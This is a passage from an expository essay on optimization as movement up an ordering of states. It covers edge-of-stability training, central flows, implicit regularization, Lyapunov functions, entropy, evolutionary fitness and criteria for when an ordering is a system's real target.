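Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that gradient descent usually does not lower the loss at every step. They used all the training examples at each step, so random sampling could not explain any rise in the loss. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose during training but never reached the threshold. With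 a step size of 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings were too small to matter at first, and the loss kept falling, but about 215 steps after the sharpness reached the threshold, the loss jumped.

The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, but training did not break down. The loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods. The researchers called this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven types of network trained on the same 5,000 pictures, each with two loss functions, and in a language model. When they cut the step size partway through a run, raising the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold, which shows that the step size had been limiting it.

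Avoiding the edge of stability would have taken many more steps. In one standard image-recognition network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the researchers followed the gradient flow. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would have needed a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues also tried adjusting the step size continually so that the loss fell, and the network therefore moved up the ranking, at every step. For the networks they tested, this performed much worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

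### The smoothed path

The 2021 experiments left open why the swings do not grow without limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give an explanation that builds on earlier work by Damian and others. Suppose that the weights have swung a distance x from their average position w along the sharpest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at the displaced position is approximately

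∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w).

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the average position. The second pushes the weights back across the valley and changes sign with x, so it cancels out over many swings. The third contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides and does not cancel. It moves the weights toward lower sharpness. The larger the swings, the stronger this push, and it eventually brings the sharpness below the threshold, where the swings die down.

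Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path that the paper calls the central flow. When only one direction has reached the threshold, the path follows the equation

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is now the average of x². While the ordinary gradient would push the sharpness higher, σ² takes the one value that keeps it at exactly 2/η. When the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as the gradient flow.

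The paper proves that the loss never rises along the central flow, the smoothed path of the weights. The actual weights have a higher loss on average, because they swing between the walls of a valley while their average position moves along its floor, and their loss often rises from one step to the next. Whether training moves steadily up the ordering by loss therefore depends on which of the two trajectories one judges.

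The smoothed path, or central flow, still does not depend on the ranking by loss alone. The step size η, which is not part of that ranking, also limits which states the path can visit. The central flow excludes any reduction in loss that would push the sharpness above 2/η, so the loss can fall more slowly than along the gradient flow. A larger step size lets training move faster but confines it to flatter regions.

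The theorem about the loss applies to the central flow, and the evidence that real training stays close to that flow is experimental. In the later paper's experiments, gradient descent stayed near the central flow and moved far from the gradient flow. It matched the central flow less closely with very large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. The theory covers only training that uses all the examples at each step.

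Other researchers have looked for full proofs in simpler settings. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) construct a simple function that shows the same behaviour and explain why gradient descent on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) continues the work on the theory. A bifurcation is a change in a system's long-run behaviour when a parameter crosses a threshold. Gradient descent on L has one at η = 0.125, where it stops settling at √2 and starts alternating between two values.

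### Modified losses

Even when training is stable, a finite step leaves the gradient flow slightly. Over a time h, the gradient flow moves the weights by approximately −h∇L + ½h²H∇L, where H is the Hessian. The second part appears because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of size h moves them by −h∇L only. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that one can account for most of the difference by changing the loss. Gradient descent on L stays closer to the gradient flow of

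L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The error after one step is then of order h³ instead of h². The added term penalizes steep places, although nobody wrote it into the loss. Researchers call such an effect implicit regularization.

The modified loss can rank states differently from the original. States 0 and 2 tie under L, but the slope of L is 0 at x = 0 and 16 at x = 2. With a step size of 0.005, their modified losses are 4 and 4.32, so the modified loss ranks state 0 ahead of state 2.

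Barrett and Dherin note that the modified loss has the same best states as the original, since the gradient is zero there. But a large network usually has many tied best states, and the added term can affect which of them training reaches. Their simplest example has two weights, a and b, and a loss that is zero along the curve where ab equals a fixed number, so all points on the curve tie for best. From the same starting point, larger steps lead to a part of the curve where the weights are smaller and the surrounding loss surface is flatter.

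Researchers disagree about how far this result applies to real training. Barrett and Dherin argue from their experiments that the approximation holds for much of the range of step sizes that people use. In the central flow paper, Cohen and colleagues find that the modified loss improves predictions slightly while training is stable but fails at the edge of stability, where most of the departure from the gradient flow occurs. Cohen and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they compared the predicted and actual paths of the weights in that regime. The modified loss is therefore a better guide to training with small steps, or to the early part of a run, than to a whole run at the edge of stability.

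Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Each batch has its own loss and so its own ranking of states. A step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise the average loss over all batches. The modified loss for a single step also depends on the current batch, as *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains.

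Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study the result of one pass through all the batches, averaged over every possible batch order. For small steps of size h, this average follows the gradient flow of another modified loss, which is the full training loss plus h/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradients. This penalty is larger where the batch gradients differ more from one another, and it can change which state is best.

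The shift appears in an example with one weight, x, and two batches, whose losses are (x − 1)² and 3(x + 1)². Their average is lowest at x = −0.5, but the batch gradients there are −3 and 3, so neither batch loss is at its own minimum. With a step size of 0.05 and a random batch order in each pass, the average position at the end of a pass settles at about −0.54. The modified loss is lowest nearby, at about −0.53. Training therefore settles, on average, at a state that ranks below x = −0.5 on the average loss.

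Smith and colleagues' result describes the average over possible batch orders, so an individual run can differ from it. It also assumes that the step size multiplied by the number of batches is small, which they call an extreme approximation, since a real training set has many batches. If the network can fit every training example perfectly, the best states do not shift, because all the batch gradients are zero there and the penalty vanishes.

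## How can a process follow an ordering that nothing in it represents?

Gradient descent uses a loss function that somebody wrote into a program. A ball rolling into a valley runs no program, but an observer can still rank its states so that the ball moves up the ranking. The ordering is part of the program in the first case and part of the observer's description in the second.

- **Only in an observer's description.** A physicist can rank the states of a rolling ball by their energy. Neither the ball nor the valley contains this ranking, and the ball would roll the same way if no physicist had ever thought of it.
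- **In code or an instrument outside the thing that changes.** A farmer weighs the pumpkins each autumn and plants seeds only from the heaviest, so the crop gets heavier over the years. The ordering is in the scale and the farmer's rule, and not in the pumpkins. A training program likewise computes a loss and uses it to change a network's weights.
- **Inside the system, which uses it.** A chess program gives a score to each position it could reach and plays the move that leads to the best score.

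A system can contain an ordering without using it. A sign in the valley reading "lower is better" would not change how the ball rolls, and neither would one reading "higher is better". Reversing the chess program's scores, however, would make it play to lose, because it uses them to choose its moves.

The location also depends on what counts as the system. The chess scores are inside a system made up of the computer and the board, but outside one that is only the board.

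### Energy and Lyapunov functions

A ball rolling in a valley overshoots the bottom, climbs the far side and rolls back, so its motion doesn't always follow the obvious criterion that lower is better. Altair uses that criterion in *Draft* for space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater. Suppose the ball has 100 units of energy when someone releases it, and friction takes 47% of its remaining energy each time it crosses a shallow, rounded valley.

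| Moment | Energy of height | Energy of motion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First pass through the bottom | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Turning point on the far side | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| Second pass through the bottom | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Turning point on the near side | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The height falls and rises again, but the total only falls. For a ball of mass m at height h with speed v, the total mechanical energy is E = ½mv² + mgh, where g is the strength of gravity. If friction is a force of size cv against the motion, the energy changes at the rate

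dE/dt = −cv².

This rate is never positive, and it is zero only when v is zero. A swinging ball has zero speed only for an instant at each turning point, so it has less energy at any later moment than at any earlier one. If states with lower energy rank higher, the ball keeps passing to higher-ranked states for as long as it moves.

A ball speeding through the lowest point of the valley ties with one at rest there when states are ordered by height, but ranks below it when they are ordered by energy. Energy distinguishes these states because a state includes velocity as well as position.

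Energy is a Lyapunov function for the ball. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (2026) defines a Lyapunov function for a system with update rule f as a continuous function u for which u(f(x)) ≤ u(x) at every state x. In other words, it is a loss function that never rises along any trajectory. The training loss is a Lyapunov function for the central flow of a neural network, but not for gradient descent at the edge of stability, where the loss rises on some steps.

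Every system has a Lyapunov function, because a constant function meets the definition. A constant function ranks all states equally, so the system never moves down the ordering. It is therefore more informative to know where a Lyapunov function strictly decreases than to know that one exists.

### Cycles

The states of a deterministic system with finitely many states can be ordered so that each step takes the system strictly higher until it stops at a fixed point (a state that is its own successor) if and only if the system has no cycle of two or more states.

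A longer cycle rules out such an ordering because each state in the cycle would have to rank strictly above the one before it, and so above itself, which is impossible. No loss function can reproduce circular majority votes for the same reason.

Now suppose there is no such cycle. A system with N states must repeat a state within N steps, and from then on it goes round a cycle. Since the only cycles are fixed points, every trajectory ends at a fixed point. We can therefore define each state's loss as the number of steps it takes to reach one. Each step lowers this loss by one until it reaches 0.

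Under the halving rule, 7 leads to 3, then 1, then 0, so counting the steps to 0 gives these states losses of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The process also follows the ordering that ranks smaller numbers higher, although that ordering separates 4, 5, 6 and 7, which tie by number of steps. Of the 40,320 rankings of the numbers from 0 to 7 without ties, 80 place every number except 0 below the number it leads to, and the rule does not determine which of these 80 is the right one.

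Most update rules follow no ordering because they have a cycle of two or more states. About 29% of the possible rules for eight states have no such cycle, and for a thousand states the share is about 0.3%. Gradient descent on (x² − 2)² with a step size of 0.13 ends up alternating between two estimates, so no replacement for the loss function could rank the steps in both directions as improvements.

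With continuous states, a system can come arbitrarily close to completing a cycle without completing one. For example, a bead might move clockwise round a ring and slow down as it approaches twelve o'clock, where it would rest. If it starts just past twelve, it goes almost all the way round and approaches twelve from the other side. It never returns to its starting point, so an observer can rank its states by how far round it has gone.

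But this ranking has a break at twelve. A bead just before twelve ranks near the top and one just after ranks near the bottom, although they are almost in the same place. No continuous loss function can fall all the way round, because its values just before and just after twelve must both be close to its value at twelve.

The mathematician Charles Conley dealt with such cases by allowing small jumps. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) describes a chain in which one follows the system for at least a time τ, jumps a distance of at most ε, and repeats. A state is chain recurrent if, for every ε, however small, and every τ, however long, such a chain leads back to it. Every position of the bead is chain recurrent, because a tiny jump past twelve sends it round again.

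Conley proved that every continuous flow on a compact metric space (roughly, a bounded space of states that includes its own edges) has a Lyapunov function. Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, describes this function as constant on trajectories in the chain recurrent set and strictly decreasing on trajectories outside it. For the ball with friction, only the states of rest are chain recurrent, and energy is such a function. Without friction, the ball would keep returning to its starting state, so there would be no ordering for it to follow. Liu extends the theorem to systems subject to chance, and Razvan, in *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, credits Hurley with extending it to spaces that are not compact.

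*Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017) presents the proof for systems that move in steps, building the function from attractors. An attractor is a set that all nearby trajectories approach, and its dual repeller is the set of states whose trajectories never approach it. Every other state moves away from the repeller and toward the attractor, so one can define a loss that is 1 on the repeller, 0 on the attractor, and falls as the system moves from one toward the other. A system has only countably many attractors, so one can add up these losses with shrinking weights, much as Debreu's condition lets one build a loss function from a countable set of states. A state that is not chain recurrent lies between at least one attractor and its repeller, so the sum falls when the system moves on from that state.

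The resulting ordering can contain more comparisons than the motion justifies. If a ridge separates two valleys, a ball can roll from the ridge into either valley but not from one valley to the other, so its motion provides no basis for ranking one valley floor above the other. The dynamics therefore give only a partial order. Ranking by energy puts the deeper valley higher, but another Lyapunov function could reverse that comparison and still decrease along every trajectory.

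### Entropy

The second law of thermodynamics can also be stated as an ordering. In *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason start from equilibrium states, such as that of a kilogram of water at a uniform temperature. They call state Y adiabatically accessible from state X if some device can change X into Y and finish exactly as it started, except that a weight may have risen or fallen. They write this as X ≺ Y, which allows ties.

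The change can be violent. Lieb and Yngvason allow the device to include a gorilla jumping up and down on the system, or a clever scientist who adjusts the strategy during the experiment. Only the first and last states matter. If someone lets go of a piston and the hydrogen behind it expands explosively, the final state is accessible from the initial one, but the initial state is not accessible from the final one. A falling weight could drive the piston back to its original position, but the gas would then have more energy than it started with.

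Six axioms describe this relation.

1. Every state is accessible from itself.
2. Accessibility is transitive.
3. If X ≺ X′ and Y ≺ Y′, then X and Y side by side can become X′ and Y′ side by side.
4. Multiplying the amount of material in both states by the same factor leaves accessibility unchanged.
5. One can split a sample into two parts in the same state and recombine them, with no net change.
6. If a change is possible with the help of arbitrarily small amounts of other material, it is possible without them.

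Lieb and Yngvason also need a comparison hypothesis, that for any two states of the same system, at least one is accessible from the other. They prove that the axioms and this hypothesis hold for a system, and for combinations of differently sized samples of it, if and only if a number S, the entropy, represents the order. One collection of samples can then change into another with the same total amount of material exactly when the total entropy does not fall. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) describes the second law as an "ordering principle".

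The proof includes a way to measure entropy. Take a kilogram of liquid water at 0 °C and another at 100 °C, and give them entropies of 0 and 1. The entropy of a kilogram at 50 °C is the largest hot share that a device can use, with cold water making up the rest of the kilogram, to produce that state. If the heat capacity of water is constant and we ignore its expansion, this share is

ln(323.15/273.15) / ln(373.15/273.15) ≈ 0.54,

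where the temperatures are in kelvin. An ideal engine running between 0.54 kg of hot water and 0.46 kg of cold water would raise a weight and leave all the water at 50 °C. Running the engine backward would separate the water into hot and cold again. Simply mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water also gives 50 °C, but this raises the entropy from 0.50 to 0.54, so no device can undo it.

Temperature ranks the states of a kilogram of water in the same order as entropy. But half a kilogram at 0 °C and half at 100 °C have the same average temperature as two halves at 50 °C, so ordering the pairs by average temperature would not show that mixing is irreversible. Any order-preserving transformation of entropy would rank the states of a single sample correctly, but only a change of zero point and unit also preserves the ranking of combinations of samples.

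Not every pair of states is comparable under accessibility. Two grams of hydrogen and 16 grams of oxygen are comparable with 18 grams of water but not with 11 grams of water. Even for two states of one substance, comparability is "not at all obvious physically", according to Lieb and Yngvason's longer paper, *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. Earlier treatments assumed it, while Lieb and Yngvason derive it from further axioms about simple systems and thermal contact.

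The mathematics of entropy closely resembles that of utility. De Miguel, Mehta and colleagues (2001) call the similarity between the two representation problems "astonishing", and Lieb and Yngvason point out that Herstein and Milnor proved a very similar theorem in 1953. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) places that theorem within the theory of expected utility, where a gamble between two reference outcomes takes the place of a mixture of hot and cold water. A person's utility for an outcome is the probability of the better reference outcome that makes the person indifferent between the gamble and getting the outcome for certain. Similarly, the entropy of a state is the share of hot water at which a device can convert the mixture into the state and back.

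The utility comparison is true because of what a person would accept, while the entropy comparison is true because of which physical changes are possible. The scientist inside the device may want the water to stay separated into hot and cold, but this wish does not affect which states are accessible.

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematical analogy in 1960 but objected to treating the quantities as the same. Smith and Foley (2008) quote his question, "Why should 'utility' be literally identified with entropy, energy, or anything else?" *Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024) applies Lieb and Yngvason's approach to an economy and interprets the resulting entropy as an aggregate utility. That interpretation depends on assumptions about economic behaviour that the theorem about orderings does not need.

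The six axioms also don't determine which end of the ordering is the top. Reversing every comparison turns S into −S, and the axioms and the comparison hypothesis remain true. *Ambiguities in order-theoretic formulations of thermodynamics* (2014) also stresses that the construction needs at least one pair of states between which change is possible in only one direction. Without such a pair, all states would have the same entropy. The direction comes from physical facts, such as that hydrogen expands when someone releases the piston.

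### Fitness

Altair observes in *Draft* that evolution is highly decentralized and has no target written down anywhere. It can still move up an ordering if each type of organism has a fixed fitness, meaning the average number of offspring it leaves.

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two types of bacteria. Each bacterium of the first type leaves one descendant per generation and each of the second leaves two, whatever the rest of the population is like. The mean fitness is 1.5. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up two thirds of the population and the mean is about 1.67. One generation later, it makes up four fifths and the mean is 1.8.

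In general, if type i has share xᵢ and fitness Wᵢ, and the mean fitness is W̄, its share in the next generation is xᵢWᵢ/W̄. Dividing the average of Wᵢ² by W̄ therefore gives the new mean fitness. The average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the new mean is at least W̄, and it is higher unless all the types present are equally fit. Without mutation or chance, selection thus moves the population up the ordering by mean fitness until only the fittest of its original types remain.

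This argument fails if a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. In the side-blotched lizards of California, a well-known case, males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour finds mates differently. Orange males hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly, which works well in the large territories of orange males. Blue males guard one or two females closely and keep yellow males away.

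Orange does well against blue, blue against yellow, and yellow against orange. These comparisons form a cycle, like the majority votes among three options, so no ranking of the colours can reproduce them. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively published a model of the lizards as a game of rock-paper-scissors in 1996. The New York Times (2026) recounts that Sinervo had found orange males to be the most common for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again.

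Population states may have an ordering that the population climbs even when the colours have no ranking, but a simple model shows that this isn't always so. Let o, b and y be the shares of orange, blue and yellow males, and let their growth rates be b − y, y − o and o − b. The three rates always add up to zero, so the product o × b × y stays constant. Unless one colour is missing or the shares are equal, the population follows a closed loop back to its starting mixture, so there is no ordering that it strictly climbs. Mean fitness can't provide one because it never changes in this model.

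Now suppose each colour also does badly against itself, so we subtract s × o, s × b and s × y from the three growth rates, where s is a small positive number. The population then spirals in toward equal shares. Mean fitness can fall for part of each turn, but the product o × b × y rises throughout, at a relative rate of s[3(o² + b² + y²) − 1]. The product therefore orders the states of this population as energy orders those of the ball, while mean fitness goes up and down like the ball's height.

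The real lizards seem to be closer to the second model. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) fitted a model to about 25 years of data from a natural population and 14 years from three populations that researchers had started with different mixtures of colours. The estimates confirmed the rock-paper-scissors cycle, but each colour also did worst against itself. Without disturbances, the fitted model settles at a fixed mixture. However, it includes random variation and the effects of heat and crowding, which can keep displacing the population from that mixture, and it reproduces the observed cycles of four to five years.

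Recent genetic evidence weakens the details of this fit. Friedman and colleagues tracked three variants of a gene, one for each colour. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two. All 44 orange males in their sample had two copies of the orange variant, and 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue variant. Yellow males had no variant of their own and were mostly similar to blue males. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant turns yellow if he fails to win a territory. The estimated strength of the pull toward a fixed mixture may depend on how lizards inherit their colours, but the field evidence that the colours cycle does not.

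### Target sets

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition of an optimizing system that does not mention an ordering. Such a system tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which keeps growing toward its full size after someone cuts off a branch. Flint's definition does not require the system to explicitly represent an objective, though some researchers reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that do.

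Flint's leading example is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². Someone can stop the program partway through, overwrite its current estimate and let it continue. With a step size of 0.05, changing the estimate to 1.7 gives 1.397, 1.411 and 1.413 on the next three steps, and the program still ends at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a working variable like this.

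The basin is smaller than Flint describes, since it doesn't include every number that the computer can store as an estimate. If someone changes the estimate to −1, the program goes to −√2, and if they change it to 0, the program stays there. At 5, the slope is so steep that the next two estimates are −18 and about 1,141, and they keep growing in magnitude. The program recovers from many disturbances, but only within limits that depend on both the step size and the loss function.

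Flint treats the whole physical computer as the system here, so the formula for the loss is inside it. Changing the 2 in that formula to a 3 would send the estimate to √3 instead. Flint calls this property retargetability, meaning that a tiny physical change can give the system a new target without making it worse at reaching its target. A ball in a valley lacks the property, because moving its resting place means reshaping the valley. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all of its cells. Retargetability is therefore some evidence that a system contains an ordering and uses it, as the chess program does.

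Other systems do not meet the definition at all. If someone nudges a satellite, it stays in its new orbit. Moving one of several colliding billiard balls changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back, so the basin is no larger than the target set. The universe as a whole hardly qualifies either. It moves toward maximum entropy, but nearly all of its possible configurations are close to that maximum, so the target set fills almost the entire basin.

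One reader pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant if the basin is fully specified. A disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it a new starting point, from which it still reaches the target. The condition is still useful in practice because it draws attention to which parts of a system one can change. A robot that pushes the ball to the bottom of the valley can get it past a barrier that would stop a ball rolling on its own, but cutting one wire in the robot may stop it from pushing at all.

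A target set amounts to an ordering with two levels, like the criterion for Altair's rocket, with the target states tied at the top and all others tied at the bottom. This ordering doesn't reflect partial progress, so estimates of 1.41 and 1.7 tie if the only target is the closest number to √2 that the computer can store. Flint's definition doesn't require ranking these estimates, because it depends only on whether the program eventually reaches the target.

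A second reader objected that some goals have no target set. If someone's goal is to travel as fast as possible, a higher speed is always better. If we take all speeds above 100 km/h as the target, then 110 and 200 km/h tie, and any effort to get from one to the other doesn't count under the definition. The same problem arises with any higher threshold. Flint had already considered a similar case, a person who works to make money, where there is no highest bank balance and the target is, in Flint's words, "a continuous gradient".

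We can describe the traveller's goal with many target sets instead of one, using a set for each possible threshold that contains all speeds above it. These sets nest like the sub-level sets of a loss function, and together they determine a full ranking of speeds. A full ranking can therefore express any goal that a single target set can, as well as goals that have no best state.

Flint came to think that optimization could be defined using a ranking of states, but saw a problem with rankings in which all states tie. A rock lying in a box never moves down such a ranking, and Flint did not want to count the rock as optimizing anything. A definition that uses a target set allows one to compare the size of that set with the size of the basin, and for the rock the two are equal. A definition based on rankings would need its own measure of how narrowly a system's behaviour is confined.

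## If some ordering fits any process, when is one really its target?

Suppose someone shakes a box of twenty numbered coins and they land HTTHH HTHTT THHTH TTHTH. One possible ordering puts this result on top and ties all the others at the bottom. By that ordering, the shake moved the coins to the best of 1,048,576 possible states. The same trick works for any trajectory, because an observer can always put its last state on top and call the process a perfect optimizer.

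Scoring the process does not reveal that the ordering was chosen to fit the outcome. The usual score comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. It is based on the probability that a system would, without optimization, land in a state ranked at least as high as the one it reached. Each halving of that probability adds one bit. The coins score 20 bits, the highest possible, and would have done so however they landed. Altair points out that if the states are continuous, a single state usually has probability zero, so the score is infinite.

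Goals raise the same problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every deterministic behaviour of a system with inputs and outputs is uniquely optimal for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the system's surroundings. An observer who is free to choose both need only suppose the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of achieving the goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which can be described as having that goal. One could likewise say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

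Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* lists such trivial targets among its difficult cases. The group doubts that they are a serious problem for the idea of optimization, but thinks a good definition has to explain what is wrong with them.

### Twenty heads in a row

Altair's explanation starts with a similar puzzle about probability. A fair coin is exactly as likely to produce twenty heads in a row as the jumble above, yet anyone who saw twenty heads would suspect the coin. Altair thinks people compare hypotheses without noticing. Suppose someone begins with a probability of 0.999 that the coin is fair and 0.0001 that it always lands heads. Bayes' theorem multiplies each of these by the probability of twenty heads under that hypothesis.

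| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Probability of 20 heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.999 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.00000095 |
| Always heads | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The odds are now about 105 to 1 in favor of the coin that always lands heads. The fair coin would still have been more likely after thirteen heads, but not after fourteen.

The jumble also has a hypothesis that fits it perfectly, namely a coin that always produces that exact sequence. But there are 1,048,576 such hypotheses, one for each sequence. If they share the 0.0001 equally, each starts with a probability of about one in ten billion. The odds against a rigged coin are 9,990 to 1 both before and after the flips, because the low starting probability of the hypothesis offsets its perfect fit.

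Altair treats orderings the same way. The fair coin corresponds to the hypothesis that a system reached its final state by chance, and the rigged coin to some mechanism that moves the system toward that state. An ordering made up to suit the final state fits perfectly but has a negligible prior probability. This reply assumes that the observer has some idea of what the system does by default. Altair accepts this, since without one no outcome would look surprising.

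The calculation rules out the fair coin more firmly than it identifies the mechanism. Altair's two priors leave 0.0009 for other hypotheses, such as a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If that hypothesis had a prior of 0.0009, its product would be about 0.00011, slightly higher than the product for the coin that always lands heads.

### The shortest program

An observer still has to decide which final states are special enough to be given a noticeable prior probability. Altair proposes using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence on some fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A very short program can print a million heads in a row. Most sequences of a million flips have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program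 more than ten binary digits shorter than itself.

If the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra binary digit in its program, a made-up ordering loses in prior probability what it gains in fit. An ordering that ranks one particular random sequence of a million coin flips highest must contain that sequence, so it takes about a million digits to write down. It raises the probability of the result from 1 in 2^1,000,000 to certainty, but its length lowers its prior by about the same factor.

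The rule "more heads is better" takes only a line to state. Suppose a million coins land with 520,000 heads. Only about one sequence in 2^1,161 has at least that many. Giving this sequence's position in a list of all those sequences therefore takes about 1,160 fewer bits than writing out the flips, and that saving is much larger than the length of the rule. Altair expected that optimization by any criterion a computer can evaluate would lower complexity in this way. Altair also gives a reason to expect real targets to have short descriptions. If a process contains its own ordering, the ordering has to fit into one part of the system, so its description must be much smaller than that of a complete state.

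The binary digits of π look like coin flips, but a short program prints them, so the test can detect patterns that nobody would notice by eye. The test has two well-known limits.

- **The choice of computer.** Two universal computers can assign different complexities to the same sequence. The difference is never more than a fixed number of digits, the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other. This hardly matters for a million flips. For twenty it can decide the result, since someone could build a computer that prints the jumble above in response to a one-digit command.
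- **Computability.** No program can calculate the complexity of every sequence. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search for the first sequence with a complexity above a billion digits and print that sequence. But this program would be far shorter than a billion digits, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program therefore proves that there is a pattern, but failing to find one does not prove that there is none.

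Low complexity can also result from processes that few people would call optimization. If someone heats one end of a metal bar and waits, the whole bar reaches the same temperature. One number then describes the temperature everywhere in the bar, although its atoms are more disordered than before. Low complexity shows only that something other than chance produced the state, and even that conclusion depends on which features of the bar the observer describes.

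### Better predictions than a mechanical account

Yudkowsky requires more than a pattern in a system's behavior before positing a target. First, positing the target must shorten a message that records what the system does. The message could begin by stating the target and how good the system is at reaching it, and the recipient could use this to predict much of the rest. This opening counts toward the message's length. Second, there must be no better description without a target. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "it always lands heads" predicts as much as "it always wants to land heads". Altair's calculation, by contrast, would count twenty heads as evidence for either description.

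Describing a process by its target is most useful when an observer can predict where the process will end but not how it will get there. For example, almost anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, though few people can predict its next move.

One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to using its score as evidence of an optimizer. The score depends on the probability of doing at least as well by chance, while Bayes' theorem uses the probability of the exact outcome under each hypothesis. If every optimizer that could be present would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a score at least that high occurs by chance only once in 1,024 trials.

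*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates whether a target or a mechanism better predicts behaviour. In its tests, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses each move by a fixed rule that depends only on its last move and the cell in front of it, with occasional exceptions. An "agent" takes the best route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Both descriptions start with a probability of one half. The table gives the natural logarithm of 1/probability for several paths, so a lower number means a better prediction.

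| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 |

The second path gives odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent. The detour on the third path is also attributed to an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach at all. The last path is better described as a device's if an agent has to keep one goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues then changed only the observer's list of possible agents, to include ones that can change goals. The agent's figure for the same path fell to 30.3, and the agent description became the better one.

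Simplicity does not settle such comparisons by itself. A mechanical description can include a general planning program, name a goal and let the planner work out the moves. As Orseau and colleagues note, it therefore never needs to be longer than a description by goals by more than the planner's length. They suggest counting computing time as well as length. But if the time agents spend planning is not counted, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty for stating the goal. Mistakes add another difficulty, because someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring simple explanations cannot settle such cases.

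The AI researcher Daniel Filan raises a more basic objection in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). Someone who has a program's source code can compute what it will do without positing a target, so by the predictive test the program would stop being an optimizer once someone read its code. Yudkowsky accepts something like this, and remarks that a powerful enough mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine. Filan wants to recognize an optimizer by inspecting its code, and for him the definition is useless for that purpose, which is the one that matters most.

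### Interference and altered surroundings

A second shake of the box is enough to test the ordering that ranks the jumble highest. If shaking really moves the coins toward HTTHH HTHTT THHTH TTHTH, they should land that way again, and the chance of that happening by luck is less than one in a million. An observer can make up an ordering to fit one trajectory, but the ordering must then also fit trajectories the observer has not yet seen. Flint's definition of an optimizing system relies on this kind of test.

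In *Draft*, Altair describes such an experiment in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider gun keeps sending out small moving patterns called gliders, so a natural ordering ranks states by their number of gliders. The experimenter flips one cell, runs the grid for 1,000 generations, counts the gliders and repeats this for every cell. Altair expects most flips either to do no harm or to leave almost no gliders. The cells the gun needs show where the optimizer is. But flipping an empty cell that isn't part of the gun might also create a stray pattern that drifts into the gun and destroys it.

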